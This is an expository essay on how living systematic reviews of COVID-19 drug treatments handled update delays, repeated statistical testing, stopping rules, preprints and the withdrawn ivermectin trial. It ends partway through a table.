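The first version of *Drug treatments for covid-19* covered evidence up to 20 July 2020 and was published ten days later. The fourth covered evidence up to 1 March 2021 and was published on 31 March. For the fifth, the last search was on 3 December 2021, but the journal did not accept the final text until 21 June 2022, 200 days later. Cochrane's median time from search to publication, which comes after acceptance, was 152 days.

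The team searched for new trials every weekday, so searching did not cause the delay. The fifth version added 267 trials, more than the previous four combined, and two people had to extract the data from each trial independently. That work and peer review probably explain much of the delay. The reviewers found another 43 trials too late to analyse and listed them in a supplement. They could mention the RECOVERY results on baricitinib only in the discussion.

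Doctors who followed the guideline were less affected. WHO recommended interleukin-6 inhibitors in July 2021, almost a year before the published review showed that they probably reduce deaths. It recommended baricitinib in January 2022 and published the supporting data from the network meta-analysis as an appendix to the guideline. The panel worked from the reviewers' current analysis, while anyone relying on the published review had the March 2021 version unless they knew to check the team's website for interim results.

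The gap later widened. When WHO issued the fourteenth version of its guideline in November 2023, the next analysis of drugs for mild illness was still in peer review. That analysis, *Drug treatments for mild or moderate covid-19* (Ibrahim, Siemieniuk and colleagues, 2025), appeared in May 2025 and covered trials found by June 2023.

### How the updates ended

From early on, the review carried a note to readers that updates might appear for up to two years after the original publication, until 30 July 2022. The fifth and last version came about five weeks before that date. Unlike an "Up to date" label, a stated end date stays accurate if the team disbands, so a reader in 2024 could tell from the note that no sixth version was due.

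The limit was unrelated to the state of the evidence, though, and the team kept searching until May 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues describe their article as one of two that replace the living review; the other covers severe illness. They say they plan no further updates, but the article includes a box promising interim updates on the team's website.

The guideline ended in a less orderly way in the journal. In November 2023 its authors promised further recommendations as updates to the same article, starting with drugs that prevent blood clots. The journal later changed the abstract of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), which now calls the fourteenth version the final one in *The BMJ* and sends readers to WHO for anything newer. Version fourteen therefore has two texts, and a reader with a saved copy of the first would still expect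 a fifteenth version in the journal.

WHO continued to update its guideline. *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) is dated August 2025, 21 months after the previous version. Its web page lists all 14 earlier versions with their dates and links, and describes them as "now outdated".

### Partial updates and a common reporting standard

*The BMJ* replaced the whole article each time, which was unusual. In *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues (2022) collected 279 publications from 76 living reviews up to April 2021. Only 46 were full updates, which have all the usual sections and can be read alone. Another 138 were partial updates, which refer readers to an earlier version for the rest, and the other 95 were protocols and first versions.

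Partial updates are quicker to write, but readers have to piece the review together themselves, and they often lacked the information to do so. Of the 46 full updates, 43 had the usual flow diagram showing how many records the search found and how many studies the reviewers kept, compared with one of the 138 partial updates. Of all 184 updates, 42 gave no search numbers, and another 47 gave them only for the latest search.

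These counts come from the survey's main table. The abstract gives different percentages for how teams reported their searches, and lists the share that gave no numbers as 32% instead of 23%. This was the article's third version, so the abstract may have kept figures from an earlier one.

Kahale and colleagues proposed that teams keep a spreadsheet with a row for each update, and offered four flow diagram designs. They also suggested dividing a review into units that authors could update at different speeds, with the changes highlighted and the earlier text still available. WHO did a simple version of this by giving each drug its own date.

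Their survey was part of the preparation for PRISMA-LSR, the reporting standard that followed in 2024. The PRISMA group designed it as an add-on to its general 2020 checklist, the most widely used checklist for reporting systematic reviews. PRISMA-LSR is meant mainly for living reviews of health treatments, but authors can apply it to living reviews of other subjects, and most of it also suits protocols and ordinary updates. A team reviewing AI evaluations could therefore use it without waiting for a standard of its own.

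## The LIVING Project: repeated statistical testing and rules for stopping

Each time a team updates a meta-analysis, it repeats a statistical test on mostly the same evidence. If it does this often enough, a drug that does nothing will look effective. Statisticians solved this problem for single trials decades ago, but they still disagree about whether reviewers need the same solution. The LIVING Project, a Danish-led living review of COVID-19 treatments, adopted the single-trial solution. The project's cautious methods kept the team from overrating remdesivir, but the team was slow to accept that corticosteroids save lives.

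### How repeated testing produces false findings

A test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find an effect in 5% of cases where none exists. A team that tests after every update and believes the first significant result has several chances to be wrong. In *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017) put the risk of at least one false positive at 8% for two tests, 14% for five and 25% for twenty. For ten equally spaced tests it is about 19%. If the testing never stops, a false positive is certain. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson, a British statistician, with explaining the risk of repeated testing to doctors in a two-page note.

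The risk would rise faster if every test used new data. Successive versions of a meta-analysis share most of their patients, so their results tend to agree. Five independent tests produce at least one false positive 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), and ten do 40% of the time. AI evaluators who test ten new models, with fresh data on each, are closer to running independent tests. They would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of the models had the dangerous ability.

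### Trial sequential analysis

Researchers at the Copenhagen Trial Unit developed trial sequential analysis, which treats each version of a meta-analysis as an early look at one large, unfinished trial. Trial statisticians calculate beforehand how many patients they need, and they require much stronger evidence than usual to declare an effect before reaching that number.

For a meta-analysis, the number needed is the required information size. It is the number of patients that reviewers need to detect or rule out an effect of a chosen size. For an outcome such as death, the basic formula is:

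N = 4(z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference in risk that the reviewers want to detect, and p is the average of the two groups' risks. The terms z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the reviewers will tolerate. A 5% chance of a false positive gives z₁ = 1.96, and a 10% chance of missing a real effect gives z₂ = 1.28.

This formula assumes that every trial estimates the same effect. But trials differ in their doses, patients and length of follow-up, which makes the pooled result less certain, so reviewers need more patients. To find out how many more, they calculate the variance of the pooled result twice, once assuming no real differences between trials (V_F) and once allowing for them (V_R). The diversity, D², is (V_R − V_F)/V_R. Reviewers divide N by 1 − D², so a diversity of 50% doubles the number of patients.

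In the LIVING team's first analysis of remdesivir, 10.7% of patients in the comparison group died, and the team wanted to detect a 20% reduction in that risk. It allowed a 10% chance of missing a real effect. Because it had two main outcomes, it allowed a 3.3% chance of a false positive rather than 5%. With these values, the basic formula requires about 8,860 patients. Diversity was 62%, so dividing by 0.38 (1 − 0.62) raises the requirement to the team's figure of 23,310.

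The team also needs a threshold for results that arrive before it has enough patients. The test statistic, z, is the estimated effect (on the log scale, for a ratio) divided by its standard error. An ordinary test counts a result as significant if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stricter boundary in 1979:

threshold = C/√t

In this formula, t is the fraction of the required information collected, and C is a constant that holds the overall false-positive risk at 5%. For three equally spaced looks, C is 2.004, which gives thresholds of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00. The online textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists the same values. Trial sequential analysis normally uses a close variant that allows for uneven gaps between looks. With that variant, a team that has collected half the required information needs a p-value below 0.003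 instead of 0.05.

Suppose 20% of patients with some disease die, and a team wants to know whether a drug cuts the death rate to 16%. With the 5% and 10% error rates and no diversity, the team needs about 3,900 patients. The table gives invented results for three updates of 1,300 patients each, split equally between drug and placebo.

| Patients so far | Deaths, drug and placebo | Risk ratio (ordinary 95% interval) | z, ignoring sign | Threshold | Adjusted interval |
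|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 97 and 130 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) | 2.40 | 3.47 | 0.49 to 1.14 |
| 2,600 | 218 and 260 | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.99) | 2.12 | 2.45 | 0.68 to 1.03 |
| 3,900 | 356 and 390 | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.04) | 1.38 | 2.00 | 0.80 to 1.04 |

A team using the ordinary test would announce a benefit at the first update, confirm it at the second and withdraw it at the third, whereas a team using the O'Brien-Fleming boundary would never announce one. Reviewers can also set a futility boundary. Once a result crosses it, further trials are unlikely to show an effect of the chosen size, so reviewers can rule that effect out early.

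### What LIVING planned and what it published

The project's protocol, *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* (Juul, Nielsen and colleagues, 2020), specified weekly searches from 27 April 2020. Two people would add any new trials, and the team would keep the analyses up to date. A steering committee would decide when there was enough new evidence to publish, and would discuss every month whether weekly searches were still necessary. Gluud and Jakobsen, who had worked on trial sequential analysis, were on the team.

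Juul, Nielsen and colleagues (2020) published the first edition under the protocol's title in September 2020, and Juul, Nielsen and colleagues (2021) published the second the following March. If the team kept to its schedule, it had searched 28 times by the second edition's cut-off date.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 7 August 2020 | 2 November 2020 |
| Published | 17 September 2020 | 11 March 2021 |
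| Trials (patients) | 33 (13,312) | 82 (40,249) |
| Corticosteroids and deaths | Rate ratio 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93), one trial of dexamethasone; low certainty | Risk ratio 0.89 (0.79 to 1.00), eight trials; very low certainty |
| Remdesivir and deaths | Risk ratio 0.74 (0.40 to 1.37), two trials; very low certainty | Risk ratio 0.93 (0.82 to 1.07), four trials; moderate certainty |
| Hydroxychloroquine and deaths | Ruled out a 20% reduction | Ruled out a 20% reduction |

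The evidence was 41 days old when the first edition came out and 129 days old when the second did. Readers did not get results every week even though the searches were weekly, much as daily searching did not speed up the fifth version of *The BMJ*'s review.

The weekly updates still affect the statistics. A team that reruns its analysis 28 times and publishes twice has had 28 chances to decide to publish because a result looked striking. Any correction for repeated testing has to cover all 28 analyses. Trial sequential analysis can do this because it adds trials in date order and can treat each one as a separate analysis.

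Remdesivir best illustrates the value of the team's caution. In the first edition, a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes no real differences between trials, gave a risk ratio of 0.67 with an interval of 0.47 to 0.96, which would mean a third fewer deaths. The protocol required the team to rely on the more conservative analysis, so the team reported the random-effects result in the table. Trial sequential analysis showed that there were far too few patients to draw any conclusion. With four trials, most of the apparent benefit disappeared. The result crossed the futility boundary, and the team ruled out a 20% reduction in deaths. It ruled out the same reduction for lopinavir-ritonavir.

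The second edition also included two small trials of intravenous immunoglobulin, a blood product, that together suggested 60% fewer deaths. This was statistically significant on an ordinary test (p = 0.02), but the team warned that the trials were much too small to confirm or reject a realistic effect.

The team did less well on corticosteroids. Its second edition concluded that "No evidence-based treatment for COVID-19 currently exists", six months after WHO had recommended these drugs for severe illness. Its risk ratio of 0.89 was almost the same as the 0.90 in Cochrane's 2022 review. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate, but LIVING rated it very low, one level below the rating it had given when it had only one trial.

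The correction was only partly responsible. The ordinary random-effects result also missed the team's threshold, and the team judged 81 of its 82 trials to be at high risk of bias. But trial sequential analysis also affected the GRADE ratings. The team's rule was to mark evidence down one level if the number of patients was below the required information size, and two levels if it was below half that size. The corticosteroid evidence fell short, so it lost at least one level for this reason. Stricter thresholds reduce false positives but delay the recognition of some real benefits, and in a pandemic that delay can lead to deaths.

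### The case against routine correction

Julian Higgins, a statistician who introduced sequential methods to Cochrane in 1999, later became a leading critic of using them routinely. The Cochrane Scientific Committee's *Review of approaches to cumulative meta-analyses for systematic reviews* (2017) records his objections. He thought these methods created inappropriate stopping rules and encouraged people to sort results into "significant" and "not significant" instead of looking at the size of the effect and its confidence interval.

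This reasoning depends on a difference between trials and reviews. The people monitoring a trial can stop it, so they correct for repeated analyses to limit how often they stop it because of a chance result. Reviewers can't stop the trials they review, and their readers are doctors, patients and officials who face different decisions, often urgent, and need the best current estimate and an honest account of its uncertainty. On this view, it is odd for the same trials to yield a wider interval merely because an earlier team had already analysed some of them.

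There are also practical objections. Training slides from the University of York's Centre for Reviews and Dissemination suggest that the false-positive rate may not be "vastly elevated" for most updated reviews. This is plausible, since most reviews get few updates and two tests raise the rate only to 8%. The slides also note that the required information size changes over time, which can make successive updates inconsistent.

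One member of Cochrane's committee advised against using these methods with fewer than five studies, unless reviewers bring in outside information, because the differences between trials are too hard to estimate. LIVING's remdesivir analysis included two trials, and its target of 23,310 patients depended heavily on the diversity between them.

The committee decided that the question needed more evaluation. Later in 2017, an expert panel advised against using trial sequential analysis in Cochrane reviews. Gluud and Thorlund say that Cochrane has since softened this opposition slightly in its handbook. They concede that most of the more than 10,000 reviews that have used the method lacked a proper protocol or contained other mistakes.

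Wetterslev and colleagues reply that reviews do influence which trials happen. They cite four trials of cooling unconscious patients after cardiac arrest, which together suggested a 17% reduction in deaths, with an interval of 0.70 to 1.00. International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, during which nobody ran another randomised trial against no cooling or normal temperature. A larger trial then found no advantage in cooling patients to 33°C instead of 36°C. Trial sequential analysis of the first four trials gives an interval of 0.63 to 1.12 and shows that they included fewer than half the patients required, which would have given a cautious reader at the time reason to ask for another trial.

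This is a good answer to the claim that reviews control nothing, though one case can't show how often such mistakes happen. For a review with one or two updates, an ordinary confidence interval and a careful GRADE rating are probably enough. The case for correcting for repeated testing is much stronger when a team reanalyses its data every week and a guideline panel is waiting to act on the result.

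### A method that allows a look at any time

Trial sequential analysis needs a target number of patients, which is hard to set when nobody knows how many trials there will be. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't need one, called "Anytime Live and Leading INterim" meta-analysis. Reviewers can update the analysis at any time, including with data from unfinished trials, and use it to decide whether to start, expand or stop a trial.

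The method relies on e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the treatment has no effect. An e-value works like a bet in which a reviewer stakes €1 against the claim that the treatment does nothing, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Each new trial multiplies the money. If the treatment does nothing, the chance of the money ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on, so reaching €20 corresponds to the 5% significance level. If three trials multiply the stake by 4, 0.5 and 12, the total goes from €4 to €2 to €24, and the reviewer can declare an effect after the third trial without having planned in advance to run three.

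Reviewers can spare readers these details by presenting the result as a wider confidence interval. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from trials of BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine that researchers hoped would protect health workers from COVID-19. Seven trials gave a hazard ratio (a comparison of infection rates over time) of 0.98. The ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.83 to 1.16. The ALL-IN interval extends about 3.04, from 0.76 to 1.27. By the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished, the collaboration could conclude from interim data from two trials in South Africa and the Netherlands that the vaccine had no worthwhile benefit.

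At any given moment, a team would need about 2.4 times as much data to make the ALL-IN interval as narrow as an ordinary one. Ter Schure and colleagues argue that the extra data needed is much smaller on average, because a team that can look at the results at any time can often stop early.

They also use the argument about control to reach the opposite conclusion. Researchers decide whether to run a new trial partly by looking at old ones. A promising false positive attracts more trials, which reviewers then pool with the original, while a false negative may end research on the question. The trials available to a reviewer therefore depend on earlier results even when everyone behaves well, a problem called accumulation bias. Because reviewers can't control these decisions, or even know all of them, ter Schure and colleagues want an interval that remains valid whatever the decisions were.

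The extra width of the interval is unnecessary when no more trials are coming. Their example is tecovirimat, an antiviral for mpox. Five trials started independently of one another's results, and more were unlikely because the outbreak was over, so an ordinary interval was adequate. Neither ALL-IN nor trial sequential analysis can correct for badly run trials. Cochrane has begun to take notice of ALL-IN, and Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) list it as a type of collaborative meta-analysis in their handbook chapter, *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*.

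### When to end living mode

The argument that reviewers don't make stopping decisions is weakest when a team decides to stop updating its review. If it stops because the result looks conclusive, a false positive may stay in place for years. LIVING's protocol included a monthly discussion of how often to search, but its section on living methods gave no condition for ending the project.

In *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, Murad and colleagues (2023) suggest four reasons for taking a review out of living mode:

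- The evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that people need to make a decision.
- The question matters less for decisions, in the judgement of patients, health professionals, policymakers and researchers.
- Nobody expects new studies.
- The team no longer has the resources to continue.

They prefer to judge conclusiveness by the GRADE rating, because it covers more than statistics. A meta-analysis can reach its required information size even if its trials are biased or their patients differ from those a doctor sees.

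Their worked example is a living review of tyrosine kinase inhibitors, drugs that block growth signals in cells, for patients at high risk of kidney cancer returning after treatment. The team searched every week. The subtitle of the final version, *Adjuvant Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors in Renal Cell Carcinoma* (2021), calls it a "concluded" living review. Five randomised trials gave a hazard ratio for death of 1.01 (0.91 to 1.12). The ratio for recurrence or death was 0.92 (0.86 to 1.00), and the drugs clearly caused more side effects. The team stopped because it rated the certainty of both hazard ratios as high and had enough patients by trial sequential analysis.

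The second result shows that calling a finding "conclusive" involves a judgement about what matters. Its interval includes a reduction of up to 14%. The team treated this as no benefit, which is reasonable for toxic drugs that don't prolong life, but a patient who cares most about delaying a recurrence might disagree. The retired review also settled only one question about kidney cancer. A separate living review by Sipra and Riaz, *Adjuvant immunotherapy in renal cell carcinoma*, has followed a newer class of drugs for similar patients.

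The other three triggers give little indication of whether the answer is right. A team that runs out of money may stop before the question is answered, and readers need to know that money was the reason. The reporting standard *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* therefore calls for authors to state their retirement plan, or that they have none, and later to give the reason for retiring the review. A plan can be as simple as *The BMJ*'s two-year limit. Many of Cochrane's COVID-19 teams had no such plan, and their reviews lapsed without anyone retiring them.

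Some newer protocols do include a rule for stopping. *Comparative effects of treatments for geographic atrophy secondary to age-related macular degeneration*, a protocol for a living review of treatments for an eye disease, has a section on triggers for retirement. It also sets a schedule of searches every six months, with publication within three months of the latest search. LIVING's second edition would have missed that publication deadline by over a month.

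None of the four triggers covers when a team should start again. WHO reversed its position on sotrovimab because the virus had changed, and even complete certainty about the original trials would not have prevented that. A team that retires a review because the evidence is conclusive should also name the events that would reopen it. For a review of AI models, the obvious one is the release of a new model.

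## COVID-NMA: using trial results before peer review

The LIVING Project and *The BMJ*'s review searched at least once a week but often took months to publish. COVID-NMA, an international consortium led by Cochrane's French branch, put new results on a public website every week. It couldn't do this if it waited for journals to publish trials, so it relied heavily on preprints. Its members later used their database to test how risky that was.

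### From daily searches to weekly updates

Boutron, Chaimani and colleagues (2020) wrote the first protocol, *Interventions for preventing and treating COVID-19*, less than four weeks after WHO declared a pandemic. In the second version, from May 2020, they planned to search and extract data every day and to update the analyses at least once a week. Their main sources included PubMed (the largest free index of medical papers), WHO's database of registered trials and two preprint servers, medRxiv and ChinaXiv.

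The consortium divided the work into tasks and gave each volunteer only one. New volunteers read a manual, practised on sample studies and watched a video of the correct answers, then worked alongside an experienced colleague. Two people independently extracted and assessed each trial's data, as is usual in Cochrane reviews.

The COVID-NMA team found daily searching hard to keep up. *The COVID-NMA initiative* (Boutron) reports that the team had screened more than 45,000 records by hand when its website covered 92 randomised trials. It then switched to two collections maintained by others, the Epistemonikos database and Cochrane's register of COVID-19 studies. Software later took over much of the screening and statistics, but *The COVID-NMA project* (Chaimani, 2022) reports that data extraction remained slow.

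Working quickly could not make up for a shortage of trials. NMA stands for network meta-analysis, but in Boutron's early count, 55 of 61 treatment comparisons were based on a single trial. That was too few to check whether the patients in different comparisons were similar enough to combine the results. The team moved from one large network to smaller ones.

The COVID-NMA team saved its database at every update, according to Davidson's doctoral thesis from the project, *Integration of Various Types of Information in Living Systematic Reviews* (2024). Researchers with access could therefore see what the review had shown at an earlier date, even though the website displayed only current results.

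In March 2022 the consortium narrowed the review to antivirals and drugs that act on the immune system, and began updating it every two weeks. It ended the review in August 2023. The May 2020 protocol had no stopping rule, but it let a steering committee change the methods as knowledge of the disease grew. A public archive holds the successive versions and marks the older ones as superseded. The latest is the sixth, *Interventions for preventing and treating COVID-19* (2023).

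### One trial, several documents

Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020) report in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* that the review had 87 studies suitable for its analyses by mid-August 2020, 42 of which existed only as preprints. Without preprints, the review would have lost nearly half of these studies.

Using preprints created extra work. A new version of a preprint can appear at any time, and a journal may later publish an article with different numbers. Reviewers have to record which version they used and watch for newer ones. They also have to link the preprint to the article, or they may count the same patients twice.

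The first preprint from ELACOI, a small trial, covered 44 patients and reported side effects in 24% of those taking lopinavir-ritonavir. Three weeks later, a new version covered 86 patients and reported a rate of 35%. The authors had not said that the first results were preliminary, so a reviewer had no warning that they would change.

The team also checked the Retraction Watch database, a public list of withdrawn papers, and removed any trial that appeared there. This check only works after a journal or preprint server has withdrawn the paper. In one set of 251 trial reports the team collected by May 2021, none had been retracted at the time of the search, but five were later.

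### A tool for finding the journal article

Preprint servers try to add a link when a journal publishes the article, but they miss many. Cabanac, Oikonomidi and Boutron (2021) describe the consortium's solution in *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links*. Their tool searches Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly documents and held 117 million records at the time. It works in three steps:

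1. The tool sends Crossref the preprint's title and authors, and asks for up to 20 close matches dated no earlier than the preprint.
2. It divides the number of words that the two titles share by the number of different words in both titles together. It keeps a match that scores at least 80%. It also keeps one that scores as little as 10% if the first author is the same and the dates fit.
3. A researcher checks the matches that remain.

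The 10% rule allows for authors who rename their papers, but it also lets in some wrong articles. For example, "Remdesivir in severe covid-19" and "Remdesivir in moderate covid-19" contain five distinct words between them and share three, or 60%. If both had the same first author and the dates fitted, the tool would propose a link between two separate studies.

Cabanac and colleagues tested the tool on 343 preprints in October 2020. Researchers had already found journal articles for 121 of them. The preprint servers linked to 48 of these articles (40%), while the tool found 110 (91%). It also proposed a wrong article for 18 preprints, usually other work by the same research group.

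People checking the tool's matches can remove wrong ones, but they won't see the ones it missed. The tool missed 11 articles, including two from the British RECOVERY trial that it missed because the preprints listed individual authors and the journal articles were published under the group's name only. The 91% may be slightly too high because the researchers had used earlier versions of the tool to help build their list of 121 articles, so an article that both they and the tool overlooked would not count as a miss.

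When the tool found a new version or an article, two researchers extracted the new data independently, as they had for the original preprint.

### How often the results changed

Oikonomidi and colleagues measured how often this tracking mattered. They started with all 556 studies of COVID-19 interventions in the database up to 15 August 2020, including observational studies and studies of lockdowns as well as trials. For 139 of these, they could compare at least two versions of the preprint, or the preprint with the journal article.

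The results or the abstract's conclusion changed in 63 of the 139 studies (45%). In 29 (21%), an estimate moved by at least 10% or a result gained or lost statistical significance. The abstract's conclusion changed in 33 (24%), most often to add a note of uncertainty to a positive finding. New patients explain only some of the changes, since the sample size changed in just 18 of the 54 comparisons in which results changed.

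Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*. They compared the first preprint with the journal article for 109 randomised drug trials on five outcomes, including death and serious side effects. The journal article came out a median of 121 days after the preprint.

In 81 trials (74%), the preprint and the journal article agreed on every outcome. Nine trials (8%) had a small change in at least one estimate, and in one trial the direction of an effect reversed. Journal articles added outcomes in 14 trials and left some out in six. No result gained or lost statistical significance, and no trial's overall conclusion changed. With 109 trials, the true rate of changed conclusions could still be almost 3%.

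| | Oikonomidi and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies compared | 139, of several designs | 109 randomised drug trials |
| Documents compared | Preprint versions and journal articles | First preprint and journal article |
| Outcomes | Any | Five chosen by the review |
| Interim results followed by final ones | Included | Excluded |
| Studies with changed results | 42 (30%) | 9 (8%) |
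| Studies with changed conclusions | 33 (24%), including changes in stated uncertainty | None |

Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from these differences in design. Davidson and colleagues excluded 13 trials because the preprint gave interim results and the article gave final ones. That makes sense in a study of whether two reports of the same analysis agree, but a living review has to deal with such trials, which made up about one in nine of the otherwise eligible pairs.

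The 2024 findings therefore support using a preprint that reports the final analysis of a randomised trial, but they don't support extracting a preprint's numbers without checking later for changes, especially if the trial is still recruiting patients.

### What preprints and journal articles both left out

A preprint and its journal article can agree because both report the same misleading result. This may happen when investigators measure several outcomes and, after seeing the results, present the most favourable one as the main outcome.

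In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) looked for this and other gaps in the first public report of each of 251 drug trials up to May 2021. Of these trials, 130 first appeared as preprints and 121 in journals.

| What the investigators had done | Trials |
|---|---|
| Registered the trial at any time | 239 (95%) |
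| Registered it before recruiting patients | 140 (56%) |
| Made the full protocol available | 95 (38%) |
| Made the statistical analysis plan available | 72 (29%) |
| Included a statement on data sharing | 170 (68%) |
| Explained how they concealed the next patient's treatment group from the people enrolling patients | 143 (57%) |

Of the 170 data-sharing statements, 155 expressed willingness to share, most often in reply to an email. Kapp and colleagues did not test whether the investigators would share their data.

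In 104 (49%) of the 212 trials whose registered and reported main outcomes could be compared, the investigators had added, dropped or altered a main outcome. Only 16 of the 104 reports disclosed this. Some of the changes may have been reasonable responses to a new disease, but readers can't judge undisclosed changes.

Peer review did little to improve trial reporting. Reports that first appeared in journals were more likely than preprints to describe harms adequately (21% against 8%), but most other differences were small. Kapp and colleagues also compared 78 preprints with their journal versions, which appeared a median of 94 days later. Fourteen of the articles added a protocol and five removed one. None corrected a switched outcome, and only one added an explanation for the switch.

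COVID-NMA's own reviewers were better at spotting problems. Davidson reports that they found weaknesses in the methods or reporting of 446 of 500 trial reports. In 391 of those, the trial's authors could easily have fixed at least one weakness, for example by releasing the original plan. The review had no established way to send these findings to authors.

Davidson also compared trial reports with a more independent source, the results investigators had posted in American and European trial registries. In a preliminary analysis of 117 trials, the two sources agreed on every outcome examined in only 12%, and on the main outcome in 68%. Many of the disagreements were outcomes missing from one source. But in 37% of the trials, the sources gave different numbers of affected patients for at least one outcome, such as death or a side effect. An article is usually a revised preprint, so their agreement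 is weaker confirmation than agreement with a registry.

These findings suggest that reviewers could reasonably use early results if the investigators registered the trial in advance and described its methods, because reviewers can then compare what was done with what was planned. Registration did not make the estimates more stable, though. In the 2024 comparison, investigators had registered 77% of the fully consistent trials in advance, and eight of the nine trials whose estimates changed. None of these studies tested whether applying this condition would have made the review's conclusions more accurate.

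### Preprints that never reach a journal

The 2024 comparison covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. Of the 130 preprints in Kapp and colleagues' study, 52 had no journal article by October 2021. Leaving out unpublished preprints could make preprints look more reliable than they are, if journals rejected the worst ones.

When a preprint is new, the lack of a journal article may mean very little. In August 2020, Oikonomidi and colleagues contacted authors about 272 unpublished preprints and received 123 replies. Journals had accepted two of the papers, and authors had submitted another 107. Only five authors did not plan to submit. If a preprint still has no article after a year or two, reviewers have more reason to ask why. Davidson and colleagues found that published and unpublished trials had similar basic characteristics, but could not establish whether journals had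 rejected any because their conclusions were unsound.

A 2023 study reprinted in Davidson's thesis partly avoids this problem, because it includes preprints whatever happened to them later. The researchers used past versions of COVID-NMA's database to select 37 meta-analyses that each combined at least one preprint with at least one journal article. For each meta-analysis, they divided the preprints' odds ratio by the articles' odds ratio. A result below 1 means that the preprints showed a larger benefit.

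The average was 0.88, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 1.09. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of an important difference, but the preprints' odds ratios could have been from 29% lower to 9% higher. The median meta-analysis had only two trials, so the comparison could not rule out a worrying amount of exaggeration. Putting retracted trials back into the analysis lowered the average only slightly, to 0.86.

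Reviewers can handle this uncertainty by grouping long-unpublished preprints separately and showing the pooled result with and without them. They can also set a date for asking the authors for individual participant data. These checks are most needed when a single unpublished trial has a large effect on the pooled result, as happened with an ivermectin preprint that its server withdrew in 2021. AI developers' system cards would need similar checks from the start, since they never go to a journal.

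## Ivermectin: what happened to reviews when a trial was withdrawn

In 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and several colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square reporting a trial in which ivermectin cut deaths from COVID-19 by about 90%. Several review teams pooled this result with those of other trials and concluded that the drug saved lives. In July 2021 Research Square withdrew the preprint over plagiarism and faulty data, and the teams had to decide what to do about their existing reviews.

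### How the trial got into a review and out again

Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool led one of these reviews. It was an ordinary meta-analysis, not a living review, although its estimate changed several times before a journal published the review. Cochrane's ivermectin review was living. The table gives the main events for both, and for a third review by an Italian team.

| Date | Event |
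|---|---|
| 2020 | Elgazzar and colleagues post their preprint |
| 19 January 2021 | Hill's team posts its meta-analysis as a preprint |
| 5 July 2021 | *Open Forum Infectious Diseases* accepts Hill's article and publishes it the next day |
| 14 July 2021 | Research Square withdraws the Elgazzar preprint |
| 28 July 2021 | Cochrane publishes the first version of its review and finds no evidence of benefit |
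| 9 August 2021 | The journal issues an expression of concern about Hill's article and announces its retraction |
| August 2021 | The Italian team submits a review that includes the withdrawn trial |
| 8 September 2021 | The Italian review appears |
| 14 December 2021 | The Italian team publishes a correction |
| Early 2022 | Hill's replacement article appears |
| June 2022 | Cochrane publishes its second version, with a new check on the trials |

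Paul Sax, the editor of *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, gives his account in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). He heard Hill's first results around the start of 2021, when no effective outpatient treatment was readily available, and invited him to submit them. Hill had been in direct contact with the investigators who ran the largest trial, and they repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. Elgazzar was even a co-author of the January preprint by Hill, Abdulamir and colleagues, *Meta-analysis of randomized trials of ivermectin to treat SARS-CoV-2 infection*. Contacting investigators can clarify a trial's methods, but their assurances do not verify that the data are real.

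The journal received the manuscript on 20 January and accepted it more than five months later, but in that time neither the referees nor Hill's team discovered the problems in the Egyptian data. Jack Lawrence, a medical student, and several others found them soon afterwards. The records of about 79 patients were nearly identical to those of other patients. Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?* reports that the preprint gave two deaths among severely ill patients on ivermectin, while the investigators' data file had four. In the same file, every severely ill patient on standard care was in intensive care, while those on ivermectin were divided between intensive care and ordinary wards, a difference that random allocation would almost never produce.

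Hill promptly contacted Sax and offered to retract the article, but the journal did not publish an expression of concern until 26 days after the trial was withdrawn. A day later, Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021) reported that Hill's article did not yet link to the expression of concern.

The versions are also hard to tell apart. One surviving text of Hill, Garratt and colleagues (2021), *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, has the original article's permanent identifier and acceptance date of 5 July. But it describes a search up to 20 July and explains why the team left out the Elgazzar trial, so it must be a revision. It too has "RETRACTED" stamped across every page, so a reader could easily assume that it included the Elgazzar trial. According to O'Mathúna (2022), in *Ivermectin and the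 Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the preprint server also later changed its notice to an expression of concern.

### Why removing one trial was not enough

The replacement article, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington, 2022), shows how the estimate for deaths depends on which trials the reviewers trust. The table lists those results after the team's earlier ones. Collins's *Reviews of ivermectin for COVID-19* recorded the July 2021 figures before the retraction.

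| Analysis | Risk ratio for death (95% interval) |
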